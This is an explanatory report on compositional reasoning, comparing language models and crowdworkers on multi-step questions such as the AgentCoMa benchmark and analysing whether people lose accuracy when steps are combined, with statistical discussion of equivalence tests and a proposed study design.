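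Models can also fail when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Most models scored close to that, even though they were at least 99 percent accurate when the prompt stated the year directly. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

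Training data affects which facts a model can combine. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models learned 97 percent of the single facts but answered only about 1 percent of questions that combined them, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy to as much as 76 percent on new questions about those people. Accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent on questions about everyone else.

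Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a small model trained on artificial symbols could handle a new combination of facts if the fact needed for the second step had already served as a second step in training, but not if the model had only seen that fact alone. They argue that the model looks up single facts in its early layers, and its later layers only learn to output the result. In a two-step question, the intermediate answer isn't ready until the later layers, which haven't learned to look up the next fact. Running the same layers twice, a design known as a looped architecture, largely solved the problem.

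It isn't clear how far these results apply to large models, whose training text combines facts in many ways. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that models trained on invented facts, including GPT-4o, could not combine two of these facts without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A test on invented facts may therefore understate what a model can do with facts that appeared many times in its ordinary training.

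Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro 60 percent. For Opus 4 and Gemini, the prompts ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more room for computation before it answers. Without these numbers, Opus 4 scored 17 percent and Gemini 46 percent. Gemini's score is less certain because Greenblatt could not switch its reasoning off directly and counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong.

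By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer some much longer chains immediately. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each on it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that neither model had used any reasoning tokens. One group of prompts started from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade more indirectly.

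| How the question describes Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so multiplying step accuracies would predict hardly any loss from the last change, but accuracy fell by two thirds. This suggests a limit on how many facts Astra can chain before answering, although the 20 percent figure comes from only 20 attempts. Subramani suspects that a looped architecture helps Astra, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, but the prompts can't test that. The limit is higher when Astra doesn't have to recall facts. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), Astra scored 100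 percent on lookup chains with up to ten links, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5.

### Answers reached through written reasoning

When a model writes down the intermediate fact, a two-step question becomes much more like two single questions. Greenblatt's clearest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7 percent of the single facts. It scored below Opus 4's 31 percent when it had to answer two-step questions immediately, but with reasoning it answered 96.8 percent of all the questions, which had up to four steps. If it got each step right 99.7 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would answer 99.4 percent of two-step questions and 98.8 percent of four-step questions, so only two or three points of loss remain unexplained.

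Khandelwal and Pavlick found a larger remaining loss in older models. The conditional gap was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek, it was 41 percent without reasoning and 31 percent with it. These comparisons involve different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. The reasoning models were also limited to 2,000 tokens, which may have cut some of their work short. Random slips inflate the conditional gap, so some of the remaining 18 and 31 percent may not reflect a failure to combine steps.

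The small gap on Bamboogle was also measured on models that wrote out their reasoning. These models got only 69 percent of the single steps right, so they failed mostly because they didn't know the facts. More knowledge would help such a model, but a model that knows both facts and has to answer at once needs a way to use one fact to find the other.

Comparisons with people are usually fairer when the model can write out its reasoning. Subramani estimates that someone who knew the relevant facts could answer even the questions Astra often missed in under two minutes, but that person would have time to find Ulm, then the Danube, then Belgrade. A model that must answer immediately doesn't have that time. The models tested on AgentCoMa did write out their steps, so a lack of time to reason can't explain their much larger gap.

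## AgentCoMa: 61 models and 45 crowdworkers on the same questions

Alazraki and colleagues released AgentCoMa in August 2025 and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. People answered the separate steps as well as the composed questions, so the study shows how having to combine the steps affects the accuracy of both people and models.

### Writing and checking the questions

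The benchmark has 260 items, 80 for development and 180 for testing. They cover housework, online shopping, science experiments, smart assistants and travel planning. Each area has equal numbers of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, so the test set has nine items for each combination of area and operation.

Alazraki and colleagues wrote the questions, along with people from their professional networks. All the writers had postgraduate-level expertise in computing or machine learning. Each question, like the one about the garage tools, requires a choice based on everyday knowledge, followed by one arithmetic operation. Adding three numbers counts as one operation, but multiplying and then adding counts as two. The numbers had to be small enough for people to manage without a calculator.

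In one item, a lab can prepare 140 viral cultures or 200 bacterial cultures a day, and it needs 4,200 samples to test a new flu vaccine. The solver has to know that a virus causes flu and then divide 4,200 by 140 to get 30 days. Someone who thinks flu is bacterial will answer 21. The answer to another item is more debatable. Ten minutes of cardio burns 250 calories, ten minutes of strength training burns 150, and a user who wants to burn 1,000 has done ten minutes of lunges. The user has 850 calories left to burn if lunges are strength training, but a vigorous set could count as cardio.

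A second expert checked that each choice required knowledge the question didn't supply and that only one operation followed. The expert also noted any ambiguity and solved the item. If the answer differed from the key, the team corrected or rewrote the item and checked it again. This should have caught most obvious errors, though a colleague from the same professional circle may share the writer's assumptions about what everyone knows.

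Alazraki and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o to write questions, but it kept giving away the choice the solver was supposed to make. Its question about ironing included the fact that wool sweaters shouldn't be ironed, so the solver only had to multiply six shirts by three minutes.

### Testing the models

The 61 models all have downloadable weights and range from 1.5 to 141 billion parameters. Thirty are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions. The other 31 had further training in reasoning, 14 mainly by imitating examples and 17 mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

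Each model received two worked examples and answered each question once, writing out its reasoning. It always generated the most probable next token, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens.

GPT-4o judged whether the answers to the choice questions, which aren't numbers, matched the key. To check its grading, an expert graded 200 of the choice answers without seeing GPT-4o's grades, and agreed with 95 percent of its acceptances and 93 percent of its rejections. At these rates, a model that GPT-4o marked correct on 88 percent of choices would actually be correct on about 84 or 85 percent. The grading may have raised the models' both-correct rates, and therefore the compositionality gap, by a few percentage points.

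The token limit may also have widened the gap. Alazraki and colleagues considered 2,048 tokens generous for two-step questions, but models trained to reason at length can hit that limit before they reach an answer. This might explain why OpenThinker2 32B, a reasoning model, got only 71.1 percent of the single arithmetic operations right, compared with 95.0 percent for the similarly sized Qwen3 32B. A composed question takes more reasoning than either step alone, so the limit would probably cut off more answers to composed questions.

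### Testing the people

The 45 human participants came from Prolific and needed only fluent English and a high school education. They earned $16 an hour, and each answered 12 questions, no two from the same item. The test set has 180 items with three questions each, which matches the total of 540 answers, so each question got one answer and each item's three questions went to three different people.

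The conditions for people and models were unusually close. Above each question, people saw the same two worked examples that the models had in their prompts. They had to write brief reasoning and end with the same fixed sentence. They could use paper, but no calculator, search engine or AI, and the models had no tools either. The instructions warned that answers written with AI would be discarded and unpaid.

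People working at home can break such rules. But secretly using a calculator would help about as much with the arithmetic sub-questions as with the composed questions, so it would poorly explain why people do well on the composed questions in particular.

### What people and models scored

Alazraki and colleagues picked 16 recent models with 3 to 141 billion parameters to represent the 61. On average, these 16 did slightly better than people on the separate steps but far worse on the composed questions.

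| | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Both correct | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of 16 models | 88.1% | 89.9% | 79.8% | 51.1% |
| Median of all 61 models | 86.1% | 87.8% | 73.9% | 42.2% |

People solved 149 of the 180 composed questions, and answered both sub-questions correctly on 142 items. The 16 models averaged a compositionality gap of 29 points. Across all 61 models, the average gap was 27 points, ranging from 12.8 for EXAONE Deep 2.4B to 41.1 for OLMo2 32B. EXAONE Deep 2.4B got both steps right on only 36.1 percent of items, which left less room for a gap.

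Of the 61 models, 23 beat people on both steps, the choices and the arithmetic. The smallest of these was Qwen3 8B, and most had at least 14 billion parameters. The 23 models averaged only 62.6 percent on the composed questions. Llama 3.3 70B had the best composed score of any model, 73.3 percent, which is 9.5 points below people. It got both steps right on 90.0 percent of items, 11 points more than people did.

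One of Llama's mistakes on the development set is an example of such a failure. A fitness app awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. A user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two semi-professional soccer matches and four basketball games, and run one London Marathon. Llama correctly chose soccer and the marathon when asked only which events had enough athletes, and correctly counted three medals when the question supplied the number of athletes at each event. On the composed question, it also counted the four basketball games, reasoning that a session might include several matches, and answered seven.

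Training in reasoning didn't narrow the gap much. It averaged 27.5 points for the instruction-tuned models, 26.4 for those that learned reasoning mainly by imitation, and 26.7 for those trained mainly by reinforcement learning. This also limits how much of the gap the 2,048-token cap can explain, because instruction-tuned models tend to write short answers and their gap was just as large.

The size of the gap may depend more on the underlying model than on the reasoning training. Llama 3.3 70B and two reasoning models built on Llama models of the same size, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B and Reflection-Llama 70B, had gaps of 16.6 or 16.7 points. UniReason 14B and GeneralReasoner 14B, both built on Qwen3 14B, had gaps of 27.8 and 33.9 points, compared with 28.3 for Qwen3 14B.

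The development set is a partial check on these results because its 80 items are different. People didn't take it, but the same 16 models got both steps right on 76.4 percent of its items and solved 48.5 percent of the composed questions. This gap of 28 points is almost the same as on the test set, so it doesn't depend on which 180 items were in the test.

### Models with the same step scores as people

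An average over 16 models mixes weak models that fail the steps with strong models that rarely fail them. Comparing people with individual models that have similar step scores avoids this problem.

| | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Both correct | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral NeMo 12.2B | 82.2% | 88.9% | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| OLMo2 32B | 89.4% | 86.1% | 77.2% | 36.1% |
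| GeneralReasoner 14B | 91.1% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 46.1% |
| UniReason 14B RL | 89.4% | 88.9% | 78.9% | 51.1% |
| SimpleRL 24B | 87.2% | 91.7% | 78.9% | 61.7% |

Mistral NeMo is the model closest to people on the separate steps. It trails them by 2.2 points on the choices and half a point on the arithmetic, but by 37.8 points on the composed questions. It gets both steps right 3.9 points less often than people do, so weaker steps can account for only a small part of the 37.8-point gap.

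The human lead on composed questions depends on which model is compared, even among models with similar both-correct rates. UniReason and SimpleRL 24B have exactly the same both-correct rate as people, but UniReason solves 31.7 points fewer composed questions and SimpleRL 24B solves 21.1 points fewer. OLMo2 32B, whose both-correct rate is slightly lower, trails people by nearly 47 points.

The size of the human lead therefore varies widely by model, but every model in the table is at least 21 points behind. Even among models, equal accuracy on the steps is a poor guide to accuracy on the whole task. UniReason and SimpleRL 24B get both steps right equally often, but they are more than ten points apart when they have to combine the steps.

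### How many failures had both steps right

Alazraki and colleagues also report how often a model that failed a composed question had answered both of its sub-questions correctly. The average was 74 percent across the 16 models, 58 percent for the six with up to 8 billion parameters, and 83 percent for the ten larger ones.

Larger models are not worse at combining steps, even though they had both steps right in a higher share of their failures. On average, they failed 38 percent of the composed questions, and the smaller models failed 67 percent. Multiplying these rates by the two shares gives roughly 32 of every 100 items that the larger models failed despite having both steps right, and roughly 39 for the smaller ones. The larger models' share is higher because they rarely get a step wrong, so few of their failures can involve a wrong step.

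A better comparison is with the both-correct rate, which the share would equal if failing the composed question were unrelated to missing a sub-question.

| Models and benchmark | Both steps right, all items | Both steps right, failed composed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, AgentCoMa | 66% | 58% |
| Larger models, AgentCoMa | 88% | 83% |
| All 16 models, AgentCoMa | 80% | 74% |
| All 16 models, Bamboogle | 53% | 19% |

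On AgentCoMa, the two columns are close, so missing one of the steps is a surprisingly weak predictor of whether a model will fail the composed question. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions, the columns are far apart because the models mostly failed when they didn't know a fact. The AgentCoMa failures seem to come mostly from something that the sub-questions don't test.

### Benchmarks with two steps of the same kind

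Alazraki and colleagues also tested the same 16 models on Bamboogle and on MultiArith, a set of elementary word problems that each take two arithmetic operations. Experts split the questions in both benchmarks into single steps by hand. In one MultiArith problem, Kaleb buys 6 tickets for 9 dollars each and has 3 left after riding the ferris wheel. The first step is to work out that the ride took 3 tickets, and the second is to multiply 3 by 9 to find that the ride cost 27 dollars.

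| Benchmark | Steps | Both correct | Composed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | Two facts | 53% | 52% | 1 point |
| MultiArith | Two operations | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| AgentCoMa | A choice and an operation | 80% | 51% | 29 points |

The models did two operations in a row almost perfectly on MultiArith, where the arithmetic is about as hard as in AgentCoMa. A general inability to handle two-step questions therefore doesn't explain their trouble with AgentCoMa. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from mixing two types of reasoning.

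The comparison fits that conclusion but can't establish it, since the benchmarks differ in other ways. A MultiArith question usually needs every number it mentions, while an AgentCoMa question includes numbers that the solver has to ignore. MultiArith also dates from 2015, so its questions or close copies may well have been in the models' training data. Scores near 100 percent also leave little room for a gap.

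Models can also lose accuracy when both steps are mathematical. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* describes a test that pairs existing maths word problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Most leading models of the time did significantly worse on the pairs than expected from their scores on the separate problems, and smaller and cheaper models lost more accuracy.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* reports failures of this kind on harder mathematics, which often persisted even when the model was given a plan and the correct answer to every intermediate step. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it still failed the full problem in all eight attempts. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six of eight.

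That study's failure rates are hard to compare with AgentCoMa's for two reasons. First, its 354 problems were selected because an earlier version of Qwen3-8B had failed each one eight times but solved every intermediate step at least once, which favoured this kind of failure. Second, the separate tests left out the last step, which combines the intermediate results, because its answer would have given away the solution. A model could therefore pass every separate test but fail the whole problem because the last step was hard. In AgentCoMa the last step is the arithmetic, and most of the models could do it.

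A gap can therefore occur even when a question doesn't mix types of reasoning. Mixing them may still widen the gap, since AgentCoMa's steps are so easy and the loss is so large.

### Closed models and models from 2026

The ACL version of the study adds preliminary scores for eight closed-weight models from OpenAI and Google. It doesn't give their both-correct rates, but if a model gets shares *x* and *y* of the two steps right, that rate must lie between *x* + *y* − 1 and the smaller of the two. Subtracting the composed score from these limits gives the possible range of the gap.

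| Model | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Composed | Possible gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 60% | 28% | 0 to 32 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 68% | −20 to 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 0 to 16 |
| o1 | 80% | 84% | 60% | 4 to 20 |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 72% | 4 to 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 84% | 90% | 46% | 28 to 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 67% | 25 to 27 |
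| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 71% | 15 to 21 |

The three Gemini models clearly had a gap, so it wasn't limited to models with public weights. GPT-4o may have had no gap, though it was worse than people at both steps.

The OpenAI scores are weak evidence. Alazraki and colleagues say they come from an early set of 60 items, but the table includes a score of 84 percent, and no whole number of correct answers out of 60 rounds to that (50 would be 83 percent and 51 would be 85). Every OpenAI score is a multiple of 4 percent, as it would be with 25 questions. If there were only 25, one answer would change a score by 4 points. The study gives no sample size for the Gemini models.

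All of these models are old by now. The public leaderboard that Alazraki and colleagues run lists only the 16 models they chose as representative, with scores reported in August 2025. The AgentCoMa results therefore can't show whether current models still fall behind people on these questions.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence for newer models in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*. They built 300 tasks of two to ten steps, in which each step depends on the one before and needs a different skill, such as calculating and then scheduling. They compared accuracy on these tasks with accuracy on multi-step questions that needed only one skill.

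| Model | One skill | Mixed skills | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.7% | 26.0% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.4% | 22.1% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 12.6 |

All 12 models that He and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the skills were mixed, and the strongest lost the least. One common mistake was to keep using the skill from the previous step. For example, a small model answered a creative writing request with a short number after doing a geometry calculation.

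These losses are not compositionality gaps, because He and colleagues average the scores for the individual steps. A model that gets four out of five steps right earns most of the credit, whereas AgentCoMa gives none for a correct choice followed by a wrong total. Their one-skill questions also have several steps, so the comparison leaves out what a model loses by combining steps of the same kind.

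The three Qwen3 models took both tests. They lost 8 to 13 points on the mixed-skill tasks and had gaps of 31 to 35 points on AgentCoMa. The best 2026 models lost only 4 or 5 points on the mixed-skill tasks, so they would probably have smaller gaps on AgentCoMa too, but the size of those gaps can't be calculated from the mixed-skill losses. Among the Qwen3 models, the one that lost least on the mixed-skill tasks had the largest AgentCoMa gap.

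## Can the data show that people lose nothing when steps are combined?

On AgentCoMa, people did slightly better on the composed questions (82.8 percent) than on both steps separately (78.9 percent). Alazraki and colleagues report "no significant gap" for people, but they don't give a significance test of the human scores, and even a proper test couldn't show that people lose nothing when they combine steps.

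### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were no real difference. If that would happen less than 5 percent of the time, researchers usually call the difference significant. Otherwise, chance could explain the result, but so could a real difference that the study was too small to detect.

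Suppose people get both steps right on 16 of 20 items and solve 12 of 20 composed questions. That is a loss of 20 percentage points, but chance would produce a difference this large about 16 percent of the time if there were no real loss, so it isn't significant. With 200 items and the same percentages, it would be highly significant. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't prove that people lose nothing, because a small study can miss a real loss.

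*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to test for the absence of a meaningful difference. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. They then assume the true difference is at least that large and check whether the data can rule this out. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* gives an example from medicine, where researchers use such tests to check that a cheaper drug works as well as an expensive one.

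An equivalence test uses two one-sided tests to check whether the true compositionality gap, *g*, lies between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is the margin. The first null hypothesis is *g* ≥ Δ, meaning that people lose at least the margin when they combine steps. The second is *g* ≤ −Δ, meaning that they gain at least that much. If both are rejected at the 5 percent level, the gap is equivalent to zero for practical purposes. This happens when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ.

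Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to pass. For AgentCoMa, 5 points would be reasonable. That is nine questions out of 180, and less than a third of the nearly 17-point gap for Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on the composed questions.

### The AgentCoMa numbers

The total number of answers suggests that each question got only one. *AgentCoMa Benchmark* (2025), the public description of the data, doesn't mention individual workers' answers. The human scores also fit this reading, as they correspond to 152 correct choices, 161 correct calculations, 142 items with both steps right and 149 correct composed answers, each out of 180.

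The human gap is therefore (142 − 149)/180, or −3.9 points. If all the answers are independent, its standard error is

√[(0.789 × 0.211 + 0.828 × 0.172)/180] = 0.041,

or 4.1 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −12.0 to +4.2 points. It may be slightly too wide, because the two scores come from the same 180 items. An unusually hard set of items would lower both scores and have less effect on the difference.

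With a margin of 5 points, the equivalence test fails. The 90 percent interval for the loss runs from −10.7 to +2.9 points, so the data rule out a loss of 5 points (p = 0.016) but not a gain of 5 points (p = 0.39). To claim only that people lose less than 5 points, it is enough to run the first of these tests, called a non-inferiority test. The data would pass it if the 142 items with both steps right measured what one person can do.

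### Two people counted as one

For people, an AgentCoMa item counts as "both correct" if one worker made the right choice and another did the right calculation. If some people are better than others at both steps, this makes the both-correct rate lower than it would be if the same worker did both.

Suppose 80 of 100 people get every question right, whether it has one step or two, and the other 20 get every question wrong. Nobody does worse when the steps are combined. If each person answers both steps separately, the both-correct rate is 80 percent, the same as the composed accuracy, so there is no gap. If different people answer the two steps, both answers are right only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, and the gap appears to be −16 points. A study with this second design would report no gap even if the 80 capable people failed a fifth of the composed questions, because composed accuracy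 would also be 64 percent.

Models don't have this problem, because the same model answers all three questions in an item. The human and model gaps on AgentCoMa therefore measure slightly different things, probably in people's favour. Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge that their design may explain why people got both steps right less often than they solved the composed questions.

The step scores limit how large the error can be. If the same people had answered both steps, they would have got both right between 73.9 and 84.4 percent of the time, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Subtracting the composed accuracy of 82.8 percent gives a gap between −8.9 and +1.7 points. Sampling error raises the upper end to about +9, so in this least favourable case the data can't rule out a loss of 5 points.

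The true correction is probably smaller. Having one person answer both steps would raise the both-correct rate by about *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of people's true accuracy on the two steps and *r* is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 10 points and the correlation is perfect, the correction is 0.1 × 0.1, or one point. If they are 20 points, it is 4 points, which would bring the human gap to about zero.

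*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of data needed to estimate this variation. Eighteen Mechanical Turk workers answered seven logic questions each, and their scores ranged from 42.9 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. On such a short test, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 17 points among people of equal ability, which leaves a standard deviation of roughly 10 points for real differences in ability. If AgentCoMa's workers varied this much, their gap would be about −3 instead of −3.9.

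### Several answers from the same worker

A worker who misunderstands the instructions or is careless may get several questions wrong for the same reason. Twelve answers from one worker therefore contain less information about people in general than one answer from each of twelve workers, so the confidence interval should be wider.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same person. For the human average of 73.0 percent on JustLogic, Chen and colleagues calculated an interval of 64.7 to 80.0 percent by treating all 126 answers as independent. When they resampled people rather than answers, the interval widened to 64.3 to 81.7 percent. Their workers' individual scores imply a *ρ* of about 0.06, but *ρ* could be much higher on other tests. In H-ARC, for instance, a third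 of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none.

The table's correction for AgentCoMa pessimistically assumes that each worker's 12 questions were all of one kind. If workers answered a mixture, a careless worker would lower the scores on both the separate steps and the composed questions, so part of the effect on the gap would cancel out. The last two columns also assume the least favourable both-correct rate for people, 84.4 percent.

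| Correlation within a worker's answers | 95% interval for the observed gap | Upper limit in the least favourable case | Llama 3.3 70B's gap minus people's, least favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.0 to +4.2 | +9.3 | 4 to 26 points |
| 0.06 | −14.4 to +6.6 | +11.5 | 2 to 28 points |
| 0.2 | −18.4 to +10.6 | +15.3 | −1 to 31 points |

The 16 representative models had an average gap of 29 points, far above the highest limit in the table, so the claim that people lost much less than these models did on average is safe. The comparison with Llama, whose gap was 16.7 points, is less secure. It holds under the least favourable pairing of people's answers, but not if that pairing is combined with a correlation of 0.2. People still probably lost less than Llama did, because all these assumptions would have to be unfavourable to them at once for the comparison to fail.

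The workers also had a small advantage over the models. The workers' guidelines and the models' prompt both included the solved question about restaurants in Asian cities, but only the guidelines explained that some questions might need both an everyday choice and a calculation. Recognizing that a question has two steps is part of solving it, so the explanation may have raised the workers' accuracy on composed questions.

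### Other experiments on people

Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had the same 40 Prolific workers answer both single-step and composed questions, and gave them passages containing the facts they needed. The workers answered 84.1 percent of the single-step questions correctly and 80.2 percent of the composed ones. When they were given the answers to all the steps and only had to combine them, they were right 97.3 percent of the time.

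But the workers were much worse at noticing that a question had more than one step. They had just worked through many examples of simple and complex questions, yet they classified only 67.9 percent correctly, when guessing would give 50 percent. People therefore seem to combine answers easily once someone has laid out the steps, which is a narrower claim than saying that they lose nothing on composed questions. Su and colleagues also gave everyone the composed questions first, so practice could have raised the single-step score. They excluded one person who had scored very low and given answers that made no sense.

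Knowledge can be hard to separate from the ability to combine steps. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions such as which traditional cloth someone would buy as a gift in the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance. The solver has to identify the region as North Sumatra and then know its cloth. Three Indonesian graduates got the first step right 95.1 percent of the time but the whole question only 70.0 percent of the time. Without a separate score for the second step, we can't tell whether they had trouble combining the steps or didn't know the local customs.

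Artificial rules avoid this problem because nobody knows them beforehand. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught people an invented language for arranging coloured circles. If "dax" means red, "dax fep" means three red circles, while "kiki" reverses the order of whatever is on either side of it. After seeing two examples of each of the three rules, people applied them correctly to new words 84.3 percent of the time. They were right 76.0 percent of the time when they had to combine rules, and 72.5 percent of the time on instructions longer than any they had studied.

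The examples stayed on the screen, so people's mistakes didn't come from forgetting the rules. Many came from misunderstanding a rule. In nearly a quarter of their errors, people translated each word into a single circle, as if the language had no rules for combining words. These are failures on a single step, so they don't show that combining the rules was hard. The score for combined rules also comes from only 20 people, compared with 25 for the separate rules, because Lake and colleagues counted a person's answers for a stage only if the person had reproduced its examples correctly. This probably excluded some people who found the combinations hard.

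*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports an overall human accuracy of 80.7 percent on the same task. The number of participants, the accuracy on longer instructions and the share of each kind of error all match the 2019 study, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment rather than an original and a replication.

Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, ran a larger experiment with 117 people. Participants learned what three machines in a car factory did to cartoon cars, then predicted how a car would look after passing through two of them. The order of the machines could change the result. If one machine adds a window and the next paints windows green, the car leaves with a green window. If the painting machine comes first, there is nothing to paint, and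 the window added afterwards stays plain.

People got 95.4 percent of the single-machine questions right and 86.8 percent of the two-machine questions. Their most common mistake on the two-machine questions was to apply only one machine or to apply both in the wrong order. These are failures to combine steps, and they happened even though Zhou and colleagues accepted only people who scored above 90 percent on a set of attention questions.

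The limits used for AgentCoMa give a range for the gap in each of these experiments. For simplicity, the table treats every composed question as having two steps and uses the average single-step accuracy where a study doesn't report a separate score for each step.

| Experiment | Separate steps | Combined | Possible human gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alazraki and colleagues | 84.4% and 89.4% | 82.8% | −8.9 to 1.7 |
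| Su and colleagues | 84.1% | 80.2% | −12.0 to 3.9 |
| Lake and colleagues | 84.3% | 76.0% | −7.4 to 8.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 95.4% | 86.8% | 4.0 to 8.6 |

Only the car experiment has a range entirely above zero, so it's the best evidence that people lose something. But people had up to three attempts at each single-machine question, with feedback, and got no feedback on the two-machine questions. If the 95.4 percent includes later attempts, it overstates how often people would be right the first time. If first-attempt accuracy were 93 percent on each machine and mistakes were independent, people would get both right 86 percent of the time, and there would be no loss. None of the four ranges goes above 9 points, though accounting for sampling error would widen them all.

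### When there are more than two steps

Chen and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as a logical argument gets longer. Each of their 18 workers answered one question at each length from one to seven inferences.

| Inferences in the argument | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 77.8% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 83.3% |

People scored highest on the longest arguments, but with 18 answers at each length, this is very weak evidence that they lose nothing when steps are combined. A score of 14 out of 18, or 77.8 percent, has a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 91 percent. Chen and colleagues say the intervals are too wide to support a conclusion either way.

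The questions also had a flaw that could hide a decline. Workers had to say whether a statement was true, false or uncertain, and the uncertain statements generally didn't appear in the argument. Chen and colleagues found that a simple rule based on this and another pattern in the wording gets 79.6 percent of the test questions right without any reasoning, more than the human average. Workers who noticed the pattern would have had less need to follow the longer arguments.

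The evidence of a decline is clearer when people have to consider several things at once. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, 86 people answered two questions at each of four levels of complexity, which depended on how many variables interacted. At the simplest level, 87 percent got both questions right, compared with 58 percent at the most complex level, where four variables interacted.

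*Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that, according to psychologists who study this kind of complexity, young adults can relate at most about four entities in a single decision. The limit applies to what people process in parallel. Someone solving an AgentCoMa question can decide which tools are electrical, write them down and then add the numbers, so they don't have to attend to both steps at once. Good results on such questions therefore don't show how people would do on problems they can't break up this way.

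### A study that could settle the question

Giving each person all three questions in an item would not improve on AgentCoMa's design, because the sub-questions, if asked first, would show people how to solve the composed one. Asking the composed question first doesn't help, because anyone who has solved it has also answered both sub-questions.

Researchers could instead write three parallel versions of each item that require the same kind of choice and the same operation. One might be about electrical tools, another about kitchen appliances and a third about toys that need batteries. Each person would get the choice from one version, the arithmetic from another and the composed question from the third, in random order and mixed with other items. The version used for each kind of question would vary from person to person, so that an unusually easy version wouldn't favour any one kind.

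Parallel versions can't match perfectly, because if they relied on exactly the same fact, the first would give away the answer to the others. A person may know that an extension cord counts as electrical but not which toys need batteries. Researchers would therefore have to check in a pilot study that the versions are about equally difficult.

Several people should answer every question, and the analysis should account for differences between both people and items. A suitable statistical model would be

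log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = kind of question + person + item,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues used a model of this type with an effect for each person. The effects should be able to differ by kind of question, since someone may be good at everyday choices and bad at arithmetic. From the fitted model, researchers can calculate how often the same person would get both steps right, subtract the composed accuracy and compare the result with the margin.

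The required size follows from the margin. Suppose people truly lose nothing, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. If scores vary as they did on AgentCoMa, the number of three-question sets they need is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.31/0.05² ≈ 1,060.

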